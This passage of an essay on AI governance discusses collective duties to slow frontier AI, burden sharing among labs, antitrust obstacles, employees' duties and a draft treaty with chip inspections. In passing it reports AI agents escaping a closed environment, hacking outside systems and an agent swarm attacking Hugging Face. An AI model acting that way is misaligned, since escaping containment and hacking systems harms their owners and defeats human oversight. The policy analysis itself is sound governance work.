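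Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, adds a duty of restraint for emergencies. When serious harm is imminent and there is too little time to organise, people should avoid the kind of action that will combine with others' actions to cause the harm, if their restraint could help prevent it. Developers could accept this principle and keep developing AI if they think catastrophe is decades away, but not easily if they expect it within a few years.

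Kahn's 2023 paper deals with harms that exceed the sum of the wrongs in the separate acts that cause them. But a single lab might cause a catastrophe on its own. Such a lab has an ordinary duty not to endanger strangers, and that duty doesn't depend on a theory of collective harm.

### Sharing the work

Agents who agree on a collective goal may still not know what each of them has to do. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares this to telling the guests at a birthday party that the whole cake is theirs, which is informative but doesn't tell any guest how much to take. His more practical example is a student climate society that has a duty to organise a protest. One member could get the permits, another run the publicity and a third paint the banner, but they could also divide the work in many other ways.

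Schulz concludes that a collective duty does not by itself determine what each person must do. People also need a distributive scheme (a rule for dividing the work), and choosing one raises the same questions of fairness as dividing up taxes. Schulz assumes that collective duties exist, but Collins faces the same problem, because a shared goal doesn't determine who does what either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks whether the task of preventing harm should go to those who caused it, to those most capable of preventing it, or to whoever fairness picks out. Benefit is another possible basis. Suppose three labs have to pay 100 a year for a joint inspection body. Lab A leads the field but is short of cash, Lab B is close behind, and Lab C is a lagging division of a very rich company. The shares might look like this:

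| Basis for sharing the cost | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Contribution to the risk | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Benefit from the race so far | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Dividing the cost by ability to pay gives the body the best chance of being funded. But Lab C would then pay most of the bill for a danger that comes mainly from Lab A, and might reasonably refuse.

Sharing the burden by contribution fits Kahn's argument and gives each lab a reason to slow down, since a lab that adds less risk bears a smaller share. But a lab's contribution is hard to measure because it depends on what its rival does. In the invented race, a lab that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe if its rival is slow, but only 5 if its rival is racing too. Two identical labs can still split the burden equally, but each of two unequal labs could argue for the calculation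 that gives it a smaller share.

Sharing the duty by benefit would extend it to companies that train no frontier models but profit from the race, such as chipmakers. This may seem unfair to a company that profited without knowing about the danger, though ignorance is a weaker excuse once the danger is public. Benefit also overlaps with ability. Kahn reports the political theorist Catherine Lu's suggestion that people favoured by an unjust system have a special duty to change it, either because they have benefited or because their position gives them the power to act. Lu thinks victims have a duty to help as well. For AI, this would include members of the public, though perhaps their duty covers only easy steps such as voting.

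Contribution seems the best basis for dividing the burden, because it puts the burden on those who create the danger and rewards those who reduce it. But some tasks have to go to whoever can do them. Only governments can sign a treaty, and only the labs can open their own records to inspectors. In *The Tripartite Model*, Collins suggests that a member's share of a group's duty may depend on its power within the group, even if its share of the blame depends on what it contributed to the wrong.

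The parties do not need to settle each one's share before they start. Collins discusses an emergency in which three people are present and two are needed. If it isn't clear who should stay back, each has a duty to act until enough people are acting, and whoever is left should then step aside. A lab that doesn't yet know its fair share of the inspection bill can still publish the terms on which it would accept inspection.

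### Objections to a duty to organise

Lawford-Smith argues that an agent who cannot create a group alone can still signal alone, for example by adding a name to an online forum. Because this first step needs no help from others, it answers the worry that companies would have to organise before they could organise to slow the field, and so on without end.

But a signal may be useless unless others signal too, just as the first link in a human chain is useless if nobody else joins. Lawford-Smith replies that signalling is usually such a small burden that people have little excuse for not doing it, though she makes an exception for someone who would be shot for it.

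Her reply is less convincing when the step is a significant burden. In the invented race, a first step is worth 0.75 to each lab. If taking it sets a lab back by 1, the two labs gain overall, but the one that takes the step loses. Each lab would therefore rather the other took it, and organising raises the same problem, on a smaller scale, as the race it was supposed to end. A lab that gives outsiders' losses even 1% of the weight of its own still has reason to take the step itself, because the step is then worth 8.25 to it.

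A duty to "take steps" may also seem too vague for anyone to breach. Collins admits that her book does not say what counts as a reasonable burden, so a company could attend one meeting and claim it has done enough. Kahn replies that we can judge agents by whether they took sensible steps towards a body that could prevent the harm, and that the burden they must accept depends partly on how serious the harm is.

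That is enough to identify the clear cases. A company that keeps its conditions for slowing secret and ignores every proposal has breached the duty, wherever the line falls. Similarly, parents' duty to care for their children has no exact limit, yet some parents plainly neglect it. Comparing costs and chances gives some guidance for companies in between, but they will dispute the numbers, so we should be more cautious about blaming them.

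The most serious worry is that people who follow the duty will create a harmful organisation. Collins's principle requires a body that can reliably do the job, and her definition of a group agent includes dictatorships. A company that took over its rivals could slow the field very reliably. A cartel might do so too, while using the slowdown to keep prices high and newcomers out.

Kahn's version of the duty is safer because it sets standards for the body. Members must ensure that the body is legitimate and violates no moral requirement, and in her later paper Kahn calls for governance that is fair, efficient and reliable. On this view, nobody has a duty to help build an oppressive authority merely because it would work.

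Under stricter standards, a fair body takes longer to build, and AI may do harm before it is ready. One way to limit both this risk and the risk of an unfair body is to start with arrangements that are narrow and easy to end. Berg's letter named particular experiments, gave no one power over other research and led within months to an open meeting that replaced the pause with rules. A permanent authority over AI would be much harder to undo if its founders had made a mistake.

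## What AI companies owe, and what they have done

Paul Berg and his colleagues needed nobody's permission to publish their letter. A frontier developer can likewise do a good deal towards a joint limit before its rivals or any government agree to anything. If it has a duty to help organise the field, it should do at least six things:

1. State the terms on which it would slow down.
2. Let outsiders check what it is doing.
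3. Publish who inside the company can stop a project.
4. Help to design a limit that every developer could accept.
5. Ask for any legal permission that a joint limit needs.
6. Refrain from lobbying against coordination.

Stated terms are of little use without outside checks, because rivals cannot rely on a company's promise to slow down if they cannot see how fast it is moving. Refraining from lobbying is the easiest of the six, since it requires no action. If a company offers to slow down once its rivals are required to, but pays to defeat the law that would require it, it is working to prevent its own condition from being met.

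### Publishing who can stop a project

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) think companies should start by naming the people who can stop a project. They argue that people lose control of AI by delegating it bit by bit, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

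Rosenbacke and colleagues accept a company's answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others could measure, and a stop that the company has either used or tested in front of independent observers. If a company has never stopped anything, they would rather it admit that than describe a process. They also want each company to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building took two months and checking took four, everyone could see that the company was building systems faster than it could check them.

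A company can do this alone because doing so reveals how it makes decisions without revealing what its models can do, and doesn't require it to slow down. Contracts that let an outsider stop a project can come later, and so can laws. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, including football referees and the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota line stop the factory. They found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

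Naming the person responsible for each decision could make that person too cautious, or a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers ask whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, however the decision turned out. Judging only by results would encourage people to avoid difficult decisions, as a surgeon might keep his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

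A company could answer all three questions and still keep racing. But its answers would make its stated conditions for slowing down more believable, because nobody can rely on a company's promise to stop if no one there has the authority to keep it.

### Designing a limit that others could accept

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed an early design for a joint limit. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause similar work. During the pause, researchers would study the capability and add safeguards, and work would resume once the developers met certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

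Under this scheme, developers have to agree on tests but not on a pace. A company that finds something alarming in its own model has less reason to hide it, since its rivals will stop too. But a company that expects to fail has a reason to test less rigorously, and one that passes may resent stopping because of another company's model. The scheme therefore needs testers who don't work for any of the developers.

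By the autumn of 2026, other designers were trying to limit how companies use their computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes four options from the AI Futures Project. A company could temporarily stop improving its frontier models and use all its computing power to serve customers. It could reserve minimum shares of that power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. It could do its AI research only with models that lag nine months behind. Or outside assessors could cap the existential risk from each company, for example at 1% a month.

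The cap of 1% risk a month still allows a company to run about an 11% risk over a year, and assessors would struggle to tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 2%. They could measure shares of computing power far more easily.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company regularly disclose what share of its computing power went to each use, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move computing power away from capabilities research. In one example, that research falls from 64% of the total to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

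Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They doubt that a year is enough, so they would use it to build a more durable system. The disclosures would be useful even before anyone agreed on a cap. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slower pace only because each sees what the other is doing, and audited figures would give real companies similar information.

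### A plan and three replies

When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed their employees' statement in July, they asked for tools but did not commit to slowing down. Amodei's essay of 12 September made a commitment and set out a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-level access so the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the company kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

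Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He argued for haste because he worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

Three rivals answered the same day. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and committed his company to admitting evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details still needed work. Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before it began, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

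A strong signal includes a measure, a limit, a starting date and inspectors. Altman offered inspectors, which goes further than approval because outsiders can see whether they have arrived. Musk's three words committed him to nothing anyone could check. Hassabis acknowledged that the details were missing, but his reply would have been more useful if he had specified what he would need to see from the others before slowing down.

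The replies produced some organising, or at least revealed it. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time, but they list competition, profit and opposition from President Donald Trump as the obstacles to doing it together. Some of the pressure to keep going comes from the companies' own choices. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company that expects to have to slow down has a reason to avoid contracts that would make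 slowing ruinous, or at least to negotiate terms that let it use the computing power for something else.

### What the White House accord added

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang's signature is notable because Nvidia profits from the race by selling to the others.

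Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

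The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They did not agree on a common limit on how fast they develop AI, and the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves.

A company already has a duty not to endanger strangers, and a careful company would check its controls whether or not it had promised to. A promise that binds only morally still adds definite content. For example, a company can promise that a board committee will hear from an outside auditor, and people can check that far more quickly than they can settle whether the company takes "reasonable care".

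A promise also gives more people grounds for complaint. Before the accord, a company with weak controls mainly wronged the people it put at risk. If it now skips the audit, it also breaks its promise to the signatories that paid for their own audits.

Assurance is the most valuable thing a promise can add, and it is what the accord provides least. In an assurance game, a sincere promise to slow might give a rival enough confidence to slow too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise changes a company's choice only if breaking it would hurt the company, through shame, lost customers or departing staff, more than racing would help it. But the accord's signatories did not promise to slow down, so a company could keep every promise it made under the accord and still speed up.

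The regular meetings may therefore be the most useful part of the accord for anyone who wants a joint limit. Companies that start by comparing audits could later use the same meetings to compare speeds. The danger is that the companies or the government will decide that the accord is enough. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both could cite the text, which leaves room for later laws without promising any.

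### From promises to proposed laws

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept tests and audits, and allow embedded evaluators. A speed limit would rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and the last principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic was already working with embedded evaluators by then, so it had at least begun to keep its September commitment. Amodei also reported other voluntary steps towards the framework, which Anthropic hopes to formalise over time.

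Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This condition is weak because only Anthropic can tell whether its beliefs have changed. It would be stronger if it specified test results that would count as a reason to stop.

Amodei defends staying at the frontier with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts good practices attracts the best staff and so pushes its rivals to copy it. He thinks this works better if the company leads the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to do the same, which is a poor trade if the safety standards at the "top" are still inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the method works from second place, though less powerfully. This weakens the argument that a company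 must lead to make the field safer, and it means Anthropic would give up less by going a little slower than its closest rival.

OpenAI's Altman has welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Fortune reported that OpenAI briefly paused training in late September, for the second time, after its agents again escaped from a closed environment. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying the share sale may ease the pressure to impress the market, but the private money could still fund a faster race.

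OpenAI made a much older promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) objects that the charter does not define such a project or say what counts as close. A rival therefore cannot tell what it would have to do for OpenAI to stop competing.

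None of these commitments set a common pace, and the companies kept competing. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. He thinks governments will probably try it soon anyway, and will use a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. Until the companies agree on how to measure pace, neither a company nor its rivals can prove whether it has slowed down.

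By the end of November, Anthropic had done the most to admit outside evaluators and propose laws, and OpenAI had at least promised to admit evaluators. The companies had done much less to state precise terms for slowing down, the step from which their rivals would learn the most.

### How far antitrust law stands in the way

The companies can argue that the law stops them from agreeing on a pace. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without weighing their benefits, because such agreements are so often harmful. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether they help competition more than they hurt it.

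An agreement to delay new models looks a lot like a restriction on output. But the risk depends on how companies arrange it, and Felstead works through four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

| Version | How the developers come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when a model fails the tests | Considerable, because a court may treat it as illegal *per se* |
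| Mutual auditor | Each signs with the same auditor and pauses when any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests help the defence |
| Pausing requirement | A law tells them to pause | None |

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of paying subscribers across the country.

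According to Stan, the plaintiffs' complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They cite Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew what they were doing, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent.

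The duty to organise requires each company to tell the others that it will slow down if they do, and to adjust to their replies. But a plaintiff's lawyer can present this exchange as evidence of an illegal agreement, and the evidence is stronger when the companies state their intentions clearly.

A company can reduce the danger by publishing the law it would support, including the measure and the limit, and asking Congress to bind everyone. Its rivals would learn its terms without being asked to accept them. Fortune reports that even the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

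In September Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out.

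Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want binding rules and, until they exist, permission to cooperate. But Ferguson has reason to be wary, because if Congress granted the exemption and never passed the rules, the companies could coordinate without supervision.

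Antitrust experts mostly want something short of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of experts, found that most opposed a special law but many welcomed guidance from the authorities. One suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan before they carry it out. Another doubted that officials may weigh safety against competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, the Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

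The Department of Justice and the FTC have also had no joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors since 2024. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, responded to the agencies' February request for comments on possible new guidance. During the comment period, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

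Companies have some lawful ways to work together. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Gan points to a federal statute under which courts judge qualifying research ventures and work on standards by the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead would like such cooperation to go deeper. It is less clear whether the meetings planned under the White House accord would be lawful because, as Gan notes, even setting standards together may raise antitrust concerns.

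Antitrust law gives a company a fair excuse for not signing a private contract to limit how fast it develops AI, at least until the authorities give clearer guidance. It does not excuse keeping evaluators out, hiding who can stop a project, or failing to ask for a law that would bind the company and its rivals, since obeying such a law would not expose the company to antitrust liability.

### Cartels, capture and the right to set the pace

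The remark about moats reflects a wider suspicion that the leading companies want to stop the race while they are ahead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse". A respondent to the Chamber of Commerce warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

Gan's model gives the suspicion some support, because a cartel of labs that cared only about their joint profit would go much more slowly than competing labs. A company's willingness to slow down alongside its rivals is therefore poor evidence that it cares about anyone else. But a selfish motive does not show that a slowdown is bad for the public, and in the model the slowdown also makes a catastrophe much less likely.

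The terms of an agreement are better evidence of whether it is a cartel than the motives behind it. A typical cartel supplies less and charges more. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would devote more computing power to customers, who would get more use of today's models but wait longer for better ones. The wait is a loss, and the subscribers are suing over it. But a pact looks much less like a cartel if it leaves prices alone, treats newcomers fairly and expires unless somebody outside the companies renews it. Gan thinks it makes sense to distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that this distinction does not prove an exemption harmless.

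Regulatory capture, in which companies shape public rules for their own benefit, would remain a risk even if a law replaced every private agreement. A company the size of Google can pay for evaluators and audits much more easily than a new competitor can. Legislators could limit that harm by exempting developers below a certain size.

Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as attempts at regulatory capture. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from liability merely because they followed the rules. He also says he fought a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal AI law. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would have taken the opposite position on each point.

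A critic can accept that the companies are sincere and still deny that they should set the pace. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the subscribers' suit, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The objection would have merit even if the agreements were generous, because the companies' boards give no seat to the people who might die in a catastrophe or to the patients who might die waiting for a cure that faster progress would have brought.

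This is a good objection to letting companies decide, but it does not justify racing, because companies that race also set the pace for everyone without asking. Companies can meet the objection by sharing what they know and leaving decisions about the pace to others. They can disclose how they use computing power, explain which limits they could follow, and prepare to obey a limit that somebody else sets. When Trump tells them to police themselves, a company that takes the objection seriously should keep asking for a body that can overrule it.

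Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that banking supervision began with agreements among the banks and only later became legally binding. The comparison supports voluntary steps by AI companies, as long as the companies don't use them to argue against legal requirements.

### What employees owe

A company can meet its obligations only through the people who work for it. If it ought to publish its terms for slowing down, its employees have to draft and approve them. Collins suggests that a member's share of a group's duty may depend on their power within the group, and this applies well here. A chief scientist can take the terms to the people who decide, so signing *Pacing the Frontier* fulfills less of a chief scientist's duty than of a junior engineer's.

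Most employees can at least report what they see, and the timing of their reports matters a great deal. Some OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May, before the company discovered how far its agents had gone, but Rosenbacke and colleagues relate that the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An engineer who doesn't know what an anomaly means can still have a duty to others to report it to someone who might.

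Passing a warning on to executives is not always enough. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the employees who gave the warnings did what their position most clearly required, and the executives failed. Whether those employees should then have gone to the board or an outside evaluator depends on how serious the danger looked, how likely they were to be heard and what they stood to lose.

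An AI company controls much of what its employees stand to lose by speaking up. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that someone challenge each major decision before the company makes it, and that this person's pay and promotion not depend on what they conclude. An outside supervisor would know the challenger's name, but the public would not. If a manager overrode a warning, the public record would name the manager. When a company offers no such protection, some of the blame for employees' silence shifts from them to the company.

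Some employees will wonder whether to stay. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Hubinger stayed and made his worries public. Leaving ends a person's contribution to the race, and Coxon's warning helped to prompt the public agreement among the companies that September. But people who leave can no longer object from inside, and the company may replace them with someone less worried. Neither choice seems obligatory for everyone. Employees do little to help the field organise if they resign without giving a reason or stay without raising their concerns.

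Job candidates have some leverage too. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that a few such messages almost always make those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice only because they want to fit in at Anthropic. An engineer with several offers could ask each company on what terms it would slow down, and tell the ones she rejects that their answer was the reason, but only if it was. A company that changed its policy to attract people who were really choosing by salary would have little reason to keep the change.

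## What states owe one another

Anthropic can tell its own engineers to stop a training run, but it has no authority over OpenAI's. Congress could pass a law that stopped both. A state is a group agent with power over the companies inside its borders, so a state with frontier developers can slow them down even if they all object. It can also remove the fear of losing to one another that keeps them racing, because a legal limit would bind each company's domestic rivals too.

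The American share is large enough to matter by itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. The frontier would stand still for those months, so claim 5, that no single agent can slow the whole field, is not strictly true of the American government. After the six months, a Chinese company that Washington cannot regulate would set the pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that countries are in the same position as companies, since each can slow itself but none can slow the others.

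The United Nations has a decision procedure, and its Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions. On the pace of AI, the two states are therefore still an unorganised group.

A state with frontier developers has to regulate them, because they endanger its own citizens and foreigners. It also has to help build an agreement or a body that can bind other states. Both are necessary because an American law does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, and a treaty achieves little if the governments that sign it cannot control their own companies. Scher and colleagues note that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer.

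A state that regulates its own developers first can also make a more believable offer to other states to slow AI. A government that doesn't know how its developers use their computing power has little to show a foreign inspector. Trump let the companies police themselves under the White House accord, which left the US government with less to show China.

### A draft treaty for a halt

A state that accepts a duty to organise still has to work out what the joint body should do. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft treaty in November 2025. They want a halt, potentially for decades, until researchers can build superintelligence safely. That goes much further than pacing, but anyone who prefers a milder limit also has to settle who decides, what to measure, how to verify it and how to respond to cheating.

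Under the draft, an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The two states would then have a common procedure for weighing new evidence, so on Collins's account they could together have a duty to keep the field slow. But they would be a fragile group agent, because either could veto anything the technical body decided. The director-general could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

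The limits give states a line both sides can recognise, which a promise to go "slower" does not. Scher and colleagues measure training runs in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs, and would ban any run above 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Counting operations is a crude measure because a model's danger depends on what it can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

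Governments would have 120 days to locate every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so nobody could quickly break the ban using chips that inspectors weren't watching.

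Better algorithms would undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a ninth of the operations would be enough, so the sixteen unwatched chips could do in 81 days what now takes them two years. After four years, they would need nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

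Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". A government that would rather leave research free has to accept a limit on operations that keeps falling, but under the draft either superpower could block the reductions.

Members would first respond to cheats and outsiders with diplomacy, sanctions and a ban on selling them AI chips. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their AI work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage and air strikes. If a state would cheat even when sure that everyone else was complying, enforcement gives it a reason to comply. Enforcement also creates the risk that a government will attack on mistaken evidence, though the draft's procedure for settling disputes should make this less likely.

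Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all of this at once. They propose stages that begin with openness and building confidence, so a willing state can act now. Other countries could join in return for security and access to permitted AI, or under pressure from sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

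### How inspections create assurance

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and each let the other's inspectors onto its missile sites. Neither government had to trust the other first, because each could act on what its own inspectors had seen. START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

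Inspections can create assurance even if they miss a lot. Suppose two states face the same payoffs as the two invented labs in the case where a catastrophe would mean a loss of 600 for each. Each state then does better by slowing if the chance that the other will slow is above one in three. One government puts that chance at 25%, so it would race. It then sends inspectors who would catch a cheat half the time and would never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, the government should raise its estimate to 40%, and it now does better by slowing. Inspectors who caught only one cheat in five would not change its decision, because a clean report would raise the estimate only to 29%.

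If each state would lose only 100 in a catastrophe, a state gains by cheating even when it is sure the other will comply. States then have to punish cheating as well as inspect for it. In the invented race, a guaranteed fine of more than 35 was enough to keep each lab slow. If inspectors catch only half the cheats, the fine has to be more than 70.

Missiles are easier to check than chips, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Inspectors have to find the chips and then determine what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues think finding them is feasible. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent, are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably locate ones a tenth as large. To find smaller clusters, inspectors would have to rely on sales records and the host country's own police.

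Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. For now, inspectors probably need continuing physical access to them. In 2024, the researchers Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that engineers would need two to five years to build controls into chips that could withstand covert tampering by a state. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards such chips.

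A halt may be easier to verify than a modest limit on speed, because inspectors mainly have to rule out large training runs. Larsen and Dean propose that a company use no more than 15% of its computing power for capabilities research. To check that, inspectors would have to know how the company uses all of its chips.

Secret research would be the hardest to detect. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. But AI systems now do some of that work, and they are unlikely to act as whistleblowers. The draft also works best if it comes before AI can automate much of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. That point may be close, since Claude was already writing most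 of Anthropic's new code by May 2026.

Verification cannot stop a state from leaving a treaty. Inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have agreed to talk about AI. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to dangerous AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks did not cover American export controls on chips. Five days later, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue with its next round due by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News'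 *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It also fits the first stage of a treaty, in which states build confidence before they limit anything. But neither side promised to slow down. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

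China's State Council confirmed the plan in almost the same words as the White House, describing a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" in a statement quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi's remark does not show that China would accept a limit, since a country that is behind can praise caution while it catches up.

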